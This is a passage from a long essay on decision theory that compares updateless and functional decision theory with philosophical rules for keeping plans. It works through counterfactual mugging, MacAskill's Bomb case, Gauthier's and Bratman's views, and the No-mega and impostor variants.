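| Show both | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |

An updateful Alice with a low card shows it, because that saves her 25 cents. An updateless Alice compares the first two rows. Hiding her low cards costs her L = 0.5 × $0.25 = 12.5 cents on average and saves her G = 0.5 × $0.75 = 37.5 cents on high cards, so she keeps the card hidden. Showing low cards only some of the time is also worse than never showing them. If she shows them with probability *s*, her expected loss is 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars, which rises steadily from 25 cents at *s* = 0 to 50 cents at *s* = 1.

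The game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but its best policy is less sensitive to the prior. Suppose both players know that a proportion *h* of the deck is high cards. If Alice hides everything, Bob always says *h* and she loses *h*² on average. If she shows her low cards, she loses a dollar on every high card, or *h* on average. Hiding is therefore better whenever *h* is between 0 and 1, because *h*² is then less than *h*. Omega's offer, by contrast, is worth accepting only if heads was likely enough.

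### What the formula leaves open

The formula requires a prior but does not determine which one an agent should have. It also requires a line between the prior and observations. Suppose two identical machines know that Omega's coin landed tails. One learned it through a camera, while the other's programmer wrote it into the machine's starting beliefs. The first pays and the second refuses, although they know the same things. Dai's version draws the line by counting all memories and sensory data as input, but it is unclear whether the results of the agent's own calculations should count too. The agent must also have foreseen every observation it might make, which *Embedded Agency* considers unrealistic for an agent smaller than the world it lives in.

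Updateless decision theory also lacks a full method for calculating U(*w*, π). The agent must know what would happen if it had policy π, including what others would have predicted. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not specify. Working this out is difficult because the agent is a definite program with a definite output, so it actually has only one of the policies it considers.

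*Embedded Agency* shows how this can fail with an agent that knows its own source code and must choose between $5 and $10. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

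An agent that chooses between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs about what each choice earns can end up taking the $5. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. It would then not take the $10, and in logic a conditional is true when its "if" part is false, so the whole statement would be true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. An agent that evaluated policies this way might similarly prove that paying Omega earns nothing on heads, simply because it is going to refuse.

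### Functional decision theory and causal graphs

In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), the agent sets the output of its decision function everywhere at once. FDT combines two ideas that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* separates. A mechanised causal graph contains ordinary variables, such as the agent's act and the predictor's forecast, and a node for the mechanism behind each one. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule. An accurate forecast depends on this rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism behind the forecast.

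In this notation a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(act), observations], while an FDT agent maximises E[U | do(rule)]. The FDT agent intervenes on its rule instead of its act and does not condition on its observations, and these two changes together make it updateless. FDT also uses a *logical* notion of causation, in which changing a program's output changes the output of every copy of that program. An agent can treat its choice as evidence about the outcome (like EDT), as a physical cause of it (like CDT) or as a logical cause of it (like FDT). Each approach has an updateful and an updateless version, which gives six theories.

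| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | take both | cooperate | refuse |
| CDT | take both | defect | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | take both | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | take one | cooperate | pay |
| Updateless CDT | take one | defect | pay |
| FDT | take one | cooperate | pay |

The paper works out the first two columns, and the last follows from the same formulas, provided that Omega bases its forecast on the agent's decision rule. Logical causation matters when the agent plays against a copy of itself, but only updatelessness affects whether the agent pays Omega. If the predictor in Transparent Newcomb is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that takes both boxes when it sees them full can expect $11,000, and an agent that takes only the large prize can expect $990,010.

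The graphs also show what evidence each theory would need. In principle, a randomised trial could supply a CDT agent's probabilities by assigning actions to similar agents, and a trial that assigned whole decision rules could supply an updateless CDT agent's. FDT requires knowing how the world would look if every instance of a program had given a different output, which no such trial can show. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it requires only observations of how agents with different rules fare.

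Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes the same weakness more forcefully in *On Functional Decision Theory*, based on a referee report he wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. Mathematicians suppose false things when they argue by contradiction, but they then accept everything that follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. On that reading, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz asks why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is an ordinary supposition because such agents could exist.

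Schwarz's suggestion would also avoid an odd consequence of supposing something different about the theory instead of the agent. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He values even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends having children, which makes him miserable. Schwarz's replacement is close to choosing a decision rule in a causal graph, so these criticisms count against how FDT relates the agent to its predictors, not against ranking policies by the prior.

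### The visible bomb

William MacAskill argues against that practice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. An agent that pays Omega violates this principle and loses $100, while in MacAskill's example, Bomb, an agent that violates it dies.

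An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise left both boxes empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb, and no one else remains in the universe, so its choice cannot affect its reputation.

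The case is incomplete as described, because the agent's choice may depend on whether it sees a bomb. Consider an agent that takes Right if there is a bomb and Left if there isn't. If the predictor predicts Right, she puts in a bomb and the agent takes Right. If she predicts Left, she leaves the bomb out and the agent takes Left. Both predictions are self-fulfilling. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommends avoiding this problem by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do after a particular observation. That observation could be seeing a bomb or seeing no bomb, and the two options lead to opposite answers.

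Suppose the simulated agent sees no bomb. It takes Left, which is free and harmless, so the predictor leaves Left empty unless she makes a mistake. What the agent would do if it saw a bomb doesn't affect whether there is one. The payoffs therefore separate in the way the proof requires, and an updateless agent that sees a bomb takes Right, as other agents would.

MacAskill's objection works only if the simulated agent sees a bomb. Let ε be the probability that the predictor errs, and let V be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. If there is no bomb, the agent takes Left at no cost.

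| State | Prior probability | Policy: Left on seeing a bomb | Policy: Right on seeing a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor is right | 1 − ε | $0 (no bomb) | −$100 (bomb) |
| Predictor errs | ε | −V (bomb) | $0 (no bomb) |

Taking Left is better under the prior if ε × V is less than (1 − ε) × $100, that is, if ε is less than 100/(V + 100). If the agent values its life at $1 million, it should take Left as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases. With MacAskill's predictor, it should take Left unless it values its life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. An updateless agent with ordinary values will therefore take Left to save $100, even when it sees the bomb there.

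In practice, though, ε must also include the chance that what the agent has heard about the predictor is false. If there is a chance *f* that the story is false and someone puts a bomb in Left regardless, taking Left is best only if *f* is below 100/V. To take Left, an agent that values its life at $1 million must be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the predictor is genuine. Hardly anyone could be that sure, so a sensible prior would nearly always lead a real person to take Right. This makes the case less alarming as a guide to what updateless agents would do, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who can stipulate that the agent's prior meets the condition.

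### Replies and the choice of yardstick

One reply compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison works for the policy, which almost always saves $100. But unlike the gambler, who has already lost, the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live.

Another reply appeals to the link between the agent and the predictor, which *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains with a calculator. Someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42 gets the same result as the calculator because both depend on the addition function. Likewise, the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, so an agent whose procedure outputs Left will almost certainly have faced an empty box. This explains why the policy has a high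 value by the prior. A critic can accept this explanation and still object that the agent can see a bomb, so it knows that either it is in the one case where the link failed or it is about to take Right.

Defenders also argue that no theory could take Right in Bomb and still do as well as FDT everywhere else. If 10²⁴ agents disposed to take Left faced this predictor, about one would burn, while the rest would each save $100. Schwarz, who does not discuss Bomb, disputes this way of comparing theories. In his example, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, he refuses, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, and that among people who face that choice, those who pay do far better.

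Schwarz accepts that FDT agents often do better on average if one counts how rarely they face blackmail. He would instead compare how theories perform across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and by that standard selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits he cannot prove his standard is the right one. A commenter on his post replied that the cases in which FDT does worse could never occur with a perfect predictor, but Schwarz had assumed fallible predictors, as MacAskill does.

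The most ambitious reply is that an agent looking at the bomb cannot be sure it is real. It might be the predictor's simulation, and if so, its taking Left means the real agent will find an empty box. This reply only works for an agent that already favours Left. Suppose the agent cares what happens to the real agent, and starts out thinking it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is disposed to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so on seeing one it can be nearly certain that it is the simulation. If it is disposed to take Right, both almost always see a bomb. It then has about an even chance of being real, and taking Left would risk its life to save someone else $100, so it has reason to stay with Right. When a reader relayed a similar argument about blackmail, Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself,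 and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a version of Bomb in which the right box sprays the agent's living room with glitter. It proposes treating the reason for taking Left as something outside decision theory, akin to cooperating with one's past self. This is meant to make the verdicts seem less strange while keeping them the same in practice. Schwarz makes the related suggestion that a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse to pay blackmail, and that blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone.

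However, moving the reason into the agent's values changes the verdicts, unless the agent values keeping the plan above everything else. An agent that values keeping such plans at $500 gives Omega the $100 on tails and, because Omega can foresee this, receives $10,000 on heads. Faced with the bomb, the same agent pays $100 for the right box because it values its life more than keeping the plan.

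## Are there other rules for when to keep a plan?

An updateless agent keeps a plan whenever its prior favours doing so, even when it can see a live bomb. Philosophers who study planning have proposed more cautious rules. They usually consider an agent that has made a plan, may already have profited from making it, and must now decide whether to carry it out when doing so would leave it worse off. Under one of these rules, the agent pays a driver who rescued it from the desert but refuses to pay Omega.

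### Four plans that become costly

The rules are easiest to compare on four cases. In each, the agent made its plan sincerely, and nothing outside the agent enforces it.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller promised to pay $100 on arrival. The driver saw from his face that he meant it and took him to town, where the money is now due.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised the *toxin puzzle*, and Mele (1992) reproduces his wording in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. A billionaire offers someone $1 million for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives hours before the toxin is due to be drunk, and the recipient is free to change their mind after getting it. But people can't sincerely intend to do something they are sure they won't do.

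Kavka came to this puzzle from nuclear deterrence. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he describes a nation that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because a bluff might leak, but it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives an example of a *failed threat* that leaves morality aside. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop contributing, since the second needs the lane and would have to maintain it alone. The second threatens to let the lane decay if that happens. Suppose sharing the work costs the threatener $500, doing all of it costs $1,000, and losing the lane costs $3,000. The neighbour ignores the threat and stops work.

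The last case is counterfactual mugging, except that the agent heard about the game before the toss and resolved to pay on tails, but signed no contract. The coin has landed tails.

### Sophisticated choice

A *sophisticated* chooser adopts a plan only if it expects to want to carry out every step when the time comes. It works backwards, first predicting what it will prefer at the last step, then treating that choice as fixed when it considers the step before. It then picks the best of the plans it expects to follow. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) draws on an article by the economist Robert Strotz that distinguished sophisticated from *myopic* choice. Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* that a myopic chooser treats each decision as though it were the first in the plan. As a result, it can make plans that it predictably abandons.

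Once in town, the traveller will prefer to keep his $100. A sophisticated traveller knows this while he is still in the desert, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there. For the same reason, he can't intend to drink the toxin, sincerely threaten to ruin his own lane, or resolve to pay Omega. If he had acquired any of these plans, he would drop it as soon as carrying it out would make him worse off. He never breaks a plan he adopted by his own rule, but the rule lets him adopt very few plans.

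A sophisticated chooser can still use outside force to bind himself. Gauthier imagines someone who spends the night tied to a couch, with a tube in the mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, a sophisticated chooser should put up with it for $1 million. Someone who could decide to drink without being forced would get the same money and a night's sleep. The couch is an unnecessary burden, like the lawyer's contract in counterfactual mugging.

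### Resolute choice

McClennen's *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then follows it, even at a step where it would otherwise prefer something else. McClennen's account of why the later self should comply can be read in two ways, and Piper's discussion supports both.

On one reading, which Piper describes, an ex ante self controls the ex post self. It deliberates once and produces a rule that governs later choices and shapes the agent's preferences to match. The agent then keeps a plan if adopting it was best by its beliefs at the time and nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. The traveller pays, the millionaire drinks the toxin, and the agent facing Omega hands over $100. The farmer lets the lane decay, provided that making the threat was the best choice by his beliefs at the time. If the threat had a probability *p* of working, its expected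 cost was *p* × $500 + (1 − *p*) × $3,000, which is less than the $1,000 cost of maintaining the lane alone when *p* is above 0.8.

On the other reading, the later self needs its own reason to keep the plan. Piper's chapter on McClennen also presents him as requiring a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it. Failing to coordinate over time has to be worse for the agent from both standpoints. The traveller in town can defend paying, because without his resolve he would be dead. The toxin drinker can defend drinking, because the resolve earned $1 million. The farmer can't defend letting the lane decay, because his threat has brought him nothing. An agent that has just heard "tails" can't defend paying Omega either.

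McClennen's later work fits the second reading better. According to a review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a book of essays for Gauthier, he came to model commitment on coordination games, in which people bind themselves to rules that make cooperation possible. Cooperation between an earlier and a later self would presumably benefit both. But if resolute choice requires both selves to benefit, it doesn't support paying Omega.

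### Gauthier's test

Gauthier's test starts from the aim of making one's life go as well as possible. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it best serves that aim, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. Someone who will keep a promise even to their own disadvantage can make promises that others believe, and the benefit of being believed may far outweigh the disadvantage.

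He uses the idea of *intentional compatibility* to say when a past act limits a present choice. An act is intentionally compatible with the agent's earlier acts if the agent could have done those earlier acts while consciously intending to do this one. Not using an airline ticket is compatible with having bought it, since one can buy a ticket without meaning to fly, but walking away from the driver is incompatible with having sincerely promised to pay him.

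A rule that permitted only compatible acts would be too strict. Someone who promised to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting a very important interview, would have to miss the interview. Gauthier next considers holding people only to commitments that were rational to make, but this is too lenient. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50. Because offering so much was a mistake, the rule would allow the buyer to refuse to pay anything once he had the goods. A seller who knew this would never deal with him.

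His solution is to compare two expectations, both formed with what the agent knows now:

- K is how well the agent expects its life to go if it does the best act compatible with its commitment.
- N is how well it believes its life would have gone if it had never made that commitment or any alternative to it.

If K is at least as great as N, the agent keeps the plan. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent does whatever is best now. The agent can't choose N, because N belongs to a past that did not happen. The rule also doesn't compare K with what the agent would gain by breaking its word, so the traveller can't justify walking away by saying it would leave him $100 richer.

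| Case | K: keep the plan | N: never committed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in town | alive, $100 poorer | dead in the desert | pay |
| Toxin | $1 million richer, ill for a day | no money, no illness | drink |
| Failed threat | loses the lane ($3,000) | maintains it alone ($1,000) | back down |
| Omega after tails | −$100 | $0 | refuse |

The test separates assurances from threats because the traveller has to pay only after his promise has worked, whereas the farmer has to ruin the lane only after his threat has failed. According to a paper by MacIntosh, one premise of Gauthier's theory is that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. A follower of the test expects to back down, so he can't sincerely make such a threat. Gauthier withdraws his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence in *Assure and Threaten*.

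Omega's request resembles the failed threat because it comes only after the player has lost the gamble. A follower of Gauthier's test refuses, so he could never have sincerely resolved to pay. Omega foresees the refusal and gives him nothing on heads, so his expected gain is $0 instead of $4,950.

### Commitments that depend on luck

Gauthier saw this problem in a case of his own. A farmer wants help with his harvest, and can get it only by promising help in return. No help is worth 5 to him, while mutual help is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Promising looks sensible, because the expected value of mutual help is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 when he would have had 5 without it, so he breaks it. His neighbour can predict this. She gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if only she helps, and 9 if neither does. If he will reciprocate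 only when he is lucky, helping him has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, which is less than 9. She therefore doesn't help, and he gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

He could avoid this loss by following the rule Gauthier used to defend, under which an agent keeps a commitment if it still thinks the commitment was reasonable to make given what it knew then. Gauthier now rejects that rule. Someone whose threat has failed has learned that making it was not to his advantage, and he ignores what he has learned if he carries it out. The problem is worst for what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic threat*, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it if he carried it out. Such a threat may have been worth making if its chance of failing was small enough, and the old rule would then require him to carry it out after it failed.

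Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts*, argues against the old rule with a case about a victim of threats. A man trains himself to ignore threats so that he can escape someone who keeps threatening to explode a bomb and who can partly see what he is like. This is a good bet, but the threatener has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Under the old rule, he should ignore the threat and die. Under the revised rule, as Parfit states it, acting on a disposition is rational if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. The man no longer has reason to believe this, so he can hand over the coconut.

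Apocalyptic threats are a good reason to abandon the old rule, but Gauthier's argument about new knowledge also covers much milder cases. The unlucky farmer has learned how a gamble turned out, which doesn't show that he misjudged the odds. Gauthier grants that someone whose threat fails may be in exactly the situation they envisaged. An insurer might collect its $100 premium at the end of the year, and only from customers whose houses have not burned down. After a year without a fire, K is −$100 and N is $0, so a customer who follows the test would refuse to pay. If no court could enforce the premium, an insurer that knew this would never cover him.

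Counting a chance of a payout as a benefit would bring back the old rule. The customer would then have benefited, but so would the agent facing tails, which had an even chance of $10,000 and so should pay Omega. By the same reasoning, someone who made an apocalyptic threat should carry it out, because he had an excellent chance of safety. Gauthier gave up the old rule because of this last consequence.

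Gauthier prefers to let the agent commit to a *policy*, a general practice such as retaliating whenever competitors cut their prices. The agent then asks whether it is better off than if it had never adopted the policy, counting both past and expected benefits. A firm can lose money on one act of retaliation and still pass this test if the policy has been worth having overall. Carrying out an apocalyptic threat would fail the test because the disaster would outweigh everything gained from the policy.

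This helps less with Omega than one might hope. Suppose there will be exactly ten rounds. An agent that reaches the tenth without a win refuses to pay on tails, because its policy has brought it only losses. Omega foresees this and so wouldn't pay on heads in that round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as it does for an updateful agent, so the agent never gets its first win. An agent that somehow began with a $10,000 win would pay in all nine remaining rounds, because even nine losses would leave it far better off than it would have been without the policy.

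Gauthier's main complaint about sophisticated choice was that it forces agents to outwit their own rationality, for example by arranging to spend the night tied to a couch. Someone who follows Gauthier's own rule has the same problem with Omega. Before the toss, he would pay a lawyer up to $4,950 to bind him to an act that will later fail Gauthier's test. Gauthier accepts in general terms that no account of reasons can make an agent's choices look best from every point in time. According to the review of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Parfit denies that acting on a disposition must be rational whenever forming it was; on that view, it can be rational to become someone who pays the driver and still irrational to pay him.

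### Bratman's no-regret condition

Michael Bratman also looks for something between sophisticated and resolute choice, but he disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. As Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains, Bratman thinks that resolute choice is too restrictive, because it stops people from responding to a new ranking of their options. He thinks that sophisticated choice can't explain why people should sometimes stick to a plan that they currently want to abandon. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) state the condition he proposes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. It has two clauses:

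- If the agent stuck with the plan, it would be glad of this at the plan's end.
- If the agent failed to stick with the plan, it would regret this at the plan's end.

Someone who resolved to get up early but now wants to stay in bed meets both clauses if, by evening, they would be glad to have got up and would regret having slept late. Unlike sophisticated choice, Bratman's condition therefore lets a plan override a passing temptation.

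None of the four plans passes. The toxin drinker gets the million dollars whether or not they drink, so by evening they would wish they hadn't drunk it. The traveller is glad to be alive, but he would still be alive if he had kept the $100, and he wouldn't regret keeping it unless he has a conscience. The farmer would regret ruining his lane, and someone who refused Omega on tails would have no reason to regret it.

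| Rule | Hitchhiker in town | Toxin | Failed threat | Omega after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | don't pay | don't drink | back down | refuse |
| Resolute choice, earlier self in charge | pay | drink | carry it out | pay |
| Resolute choice, both selves must gain | pay | drink | back down | refuse |
| Gauthier's test | pay | drink | back down | refuse |
| Bratman's no-regret condition | don't pay | don't drink | back down | refuse |

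The condition depends on the end of the plan being the right moment to judge from. That works well for temptation, because the wish to stay in bed is brief and the agent disagrees with it both before and after. In the other four cases the agent's earlier and later judgements conflict, and Bratman sides with the later one. One possible reason is the objection in the MIT notes that a strongly resolute agent is more like a machine locked into its plan. But a traveller who is free to reconsider in this way never leaves the desert. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Edward Hinchman offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and argues that when the agent looks back, the question should be whether the acting self can trust the self that made the plan.

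Bratman is more open to keeping a plan when the agent does not stop to reconsider it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that people with limited time and attention need habits governing when to reopen a decision, and that we can judge some of these habits by their consequences. He restricts the idea to avoid the charge of "rule-worship", or following a rule just because it is the rule. A person with a firm habit of not reopening decisions might drink the toxin without thinking about it, and so might have earned the million. The habit can't guide an agent who is already deliberating, as anyone who asks whether to pay Omega is.

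### Commitments the agent never made

In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it has no plan to keep, and none of these rules gives it a reason to pay. Resolute choice applies only to plans the agent has already adopted. Someone following Gauthier's rule looks for an earlier act that limits his choice, finds none, and does what is best now. The same would happen to a traveller who had fainted before the driver arrived. He would have promised nothing, so by Gauthier's test he would owe nothing unless he had already adopted a suitable policy. The driver could foresee this and would leave him in the desert, but would have rescued him if he had been awake to promise payment.

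One side of the LessWrong exchange accepts this result for Omega, holding that an agent should sign a contract before the toss if it can, and should refuse to pay on tails if it did not sign one. The other side replied that Omega's prediction makes the two cases equivalent. An agent that sees tails can accept this and still ask why a commitment it *would* have made should bind it as if it had made one.

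A general rule to that effect would be absurd. Suppose the billionaire keeps his offer secret, checks at midnight what people intend, and reveals everything the next afternoon with a glass of toxin in his hand. If people had known about the offer, they would have wanted to commit to drinking. But at midnight they had no intention of drinking, so they received nothing, and being ready to drink in the afternoon could not have changed that. An updateless agent wouldn't drink either, because the prize depended on what it intended at midnight, not on how it would respond to the glass. A hypothetical commitment therefore matters only if someone has responded to what the agent would do, as Omega and the driver have.

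In Piper's example, a commitment can bind someone who never explicitly made it. Phoebe did not agree to drive Timothy to hospital, but she did commit herself to being his friend. Piper argues that resolute choice requires Phoebe to act as though she were carrying through an earlier commitment to drive him. This obligation follows from her commitment to the friendship, which she did choose. An agent could use the same argument for paying Omega only if it had already made a commitment general enough to cover the request.

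### Cooperating with a past self

Elias Schmied proposes such a commitment in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), the post that contains the glitter version of Bomb. He argues that everyone agrees binding oneself in advance can be beneficial. He therefore suggests making a single *great commitment* now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. In his example, a traveller arrives in town and wishes he could keep the money, but he can't bring himself to leave without paying the driver, and then realises that this is why the driver rescued him.

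As in his discussion of Bomb, Schmied's reason for paying is loyalty to one's past self. He would use decision theory to determine which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" to determine how people should force their future selves to be irrational. The closest academic theory he finds is Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, in which agents should act as they would have bound themselves to act.

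Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, since it must be good to commit to what it would have been good to commit to. But like "do what you would have precommitted to", it has no definite content until someone specifies what the earlier self knew. Schmied means the judgement to be updateless, and he explains why when he criticises MacAskill's *Global CDT*, which evaluates rules and dispositions, as well as acts, by their effects. He argues that if the coin is deterministic, heads was never possible, so an agent that evaluates its dispositions after learning this will ignore the prize on heads. The great commitment therefore needs a prior and a method for using it to choose policies. Schmied leaves these details to further research.

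He also has to explain why the agent should keep the commitment on tails. His answer is that a person who has made it deeply enough would feel that breaking it was a betrayal, and would hate themselves afterwards. For such a person, refusing Omega is worse than losing $100, so they should pay under every rule in the table. A sophisticated chooser could predict that they would want to pay, and under Bratman's condition they would regret refusing. But the problem was supposed to be about an agent that gains nothing by paying, and this person gains a clear conscience. His answer doesn't explain why an agent that can refuse without remorse should pay.

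Gauthier's test gives the great commitment some support even without remorse. A traveller who was once rescued from the desert because of the commitment is better off for having made it, even after giving Omega $100. But someone whose first encounter with a predictor is Omega's announcement of tails has only lost by the commitment, so they may drop it unless they expect to gain from it later.

Some people who agree with Schmied about what to do also object to calling the act irrational. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doesn't want to give up the word "rational" so easily, and thinks settling its meaning matters more than making the advice easier to accept. A reader of Schmied's own copy argues instead that the best decision algorithm to have need not output the rational act, just as the best moral rules may sometimes require an act that does less good than another. Schmied disagrees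 with this second reader. He thinks the seemingly irrational act really is correct, but that defending this eventually requires metaphysics, so he prefers "commitment theory" as a way to persuade others and not as his own view.

### A test for differences

The four cases differ in what has happened by the time the agent must act. The promise to the driver and the intention to drink have already paid off. The farmer's threat has failed, and so has the gamble with Omega, which the agent may never have agreed to join. This suggests a further test for any proposed rule:

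- **Explained differences.** If an agent following the rule keeps some of these plans and drops others, the rule must identify a difference that justifies this, and must give acceptable results wherever else that difference appears. If the agent treats all four alike, the rule must explain why the difference between a commitment that has paid off and one that has failed doesn't matter.

Gauthier distinguishes cases by whether the agent now expects to do better than if it had never committed itself. Under this test, the customer can keep the $100 for his insurance premium because his house did not burn down.

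## Does the answer depend on which predictors exist?

An updateless agent can pay Omega without having made a commitment, but it needs a prior to decide whether to pay. Nearly every calculation so far has included only one predictor, Omega, and adding another can reverse the decision.

### No-mega

A LessWrong user called Caspian described such a predictor, No-mega, in *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, a comment under Nesov's post. No-mega is as trustworthy as Omega, but it asks for no money and offers the agent no choice. It tells the agent about counterfactual mugging, then predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for the $100 and No-mega had never turned up. It pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have refused Omega, and nothing otherwise.

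Yudkowsky replied that he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega was predicting what he would do *knowing* about No-mega. If he had never heard of it, he would have no reason to refuse Omega, so No-mega would predict that he would pay. Caspian's wording seems to describe a prediction about someone who hasn't heard of No-mega. If so, an agent that first hears of No-mega when it appears can do nothing to earn the money.

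In Caspian's second case, the agent reads a number *p* on a magic box and can then commit itself before opening the box. With probability *p*, No-mega comes out. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays the usual game.

| What happens | Probability | Agent would pay Omega | Agent would refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-mega comes out | *p* | $0 | $10,000 |
| Omega comes out, heads | (1 − *p*)/2 | $10,000 | $0 |
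| Omega comes out, tails | (1 − *p*)/2 | −$100 | $0 |

A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and one of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only when *p* is below about 0.331. The commenter who first did this calculation used stakes of 10 to 1 and got 9/29, or about 0.310. A person's response to Omega can matter even in a world where Omega never asks, because No-mega pays people who would refuse. The commenter had at first assumed that his response could matter only in worlds where Omega exists.

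Suppose *p* is 0.5, Omega appears, and the coin lands tails. An updateless agent refuses to pay, as an updateful agent would, but it refuses because of a prize from No-mega that it already knows it won't receive. If *p* is low, the updateless agent pays because of a prize from Omega that it knows it won't receive.

Another commenter answered Caspian by inventing MetaOmega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those people whom No-mega would send away with nothing. Let P(O), P(N) and P(M) be the prior probabilities of meeting Omega, No-mega and MetaOmega. Paying is then the better policy when

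4,950 × P(O) + 10,000 × P(M) > 10,000 × P(N)

If No-mega and MetaOmega are equally likely, their effects cancel out and the agent should pay Omega. The agent should refuse only if No-mega's probability exceeds MetaOmega's by at least 0.495 × P(O).

One reader expected to meet neither Omega nor No-mega, and said that for now he wasn't precommitting either way. Declining to precommit is less neutral than it sounds, because both predictors respond to what he would do if Omega asked, whether or not he has precommitted.

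### Impostors

A stranger who claims to be Omega may be lying. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter argued that someone disposed to pay will lose money on average if there is a significant chance of mistaking a con man for Omega. Someone replied that the argument for paying holds only if the agent is absolutely sure that Omega is trustworthy.

That answer concedes too much, because paying can be worthwhile even if most requests are fraudulent. Let P(O) be the prior chance of meeting a true Omega, who then tosses the coin, and P(F) the chance of meeting a fraud who only asks for money. If the agent can't tell them apart, the policy of paying has a prior value of

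4,950 × P(O) − 100 × P(F)

This is positive as long as P(F)/P(O) is below 49.5. Since a true Omega asks for money only on tails, the agent gains on average by paying if more than one request in 100 is genuine. If exactly one in 100 is genuine, the agent pays $10,000 over 100 requests. For each genuine request there is, on average, one toss that lands heads and earns the agent $10,000, so the agent breaks even.

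An agent that can check credentials can tolerate even more frauds. Suppose every true Omega passes some test and only one fraud in ten does. An agent that pays only those who pass loses money on average only if there are more than 495 frauds for each Omega. A commenter on Caspian's case made the similar point that the commitment is to pay in exactly the situation Nesov described, not to give $100 to anyone who asks.

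All this assumes a fixed number of frauds, but an agent with a reputation for paying will attract more of them. Suppose an agent known to refuse meets two frauds for every true Omega. At that ratio, paying appears to be worth $4,950 − $200 = $4,750 per Omega. But once the agent is known to pay, it meets 60 frauds for every Omega and loses $6,000 − $4,950 = $1,050 per Omega, so it would have done better to refuse everyone and get nothing.

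The ratio that matters is therefore the one the agent would face *after* adopting the policy. Using the old ratio is like the mistake of the CDT buyer with the two boxes, who treats the seller's prediction as unrelated to his choice. The updateless formula can avoid this mistake, because U(*w*, π) includes other people's responses to the policy, but only if the agent knows how its reputation will spread. Keeping the policy secret would help, because an ordinary swindler has to go by reputation, whereas Omega can predict what the agent would do even if the agent has never told anyone.

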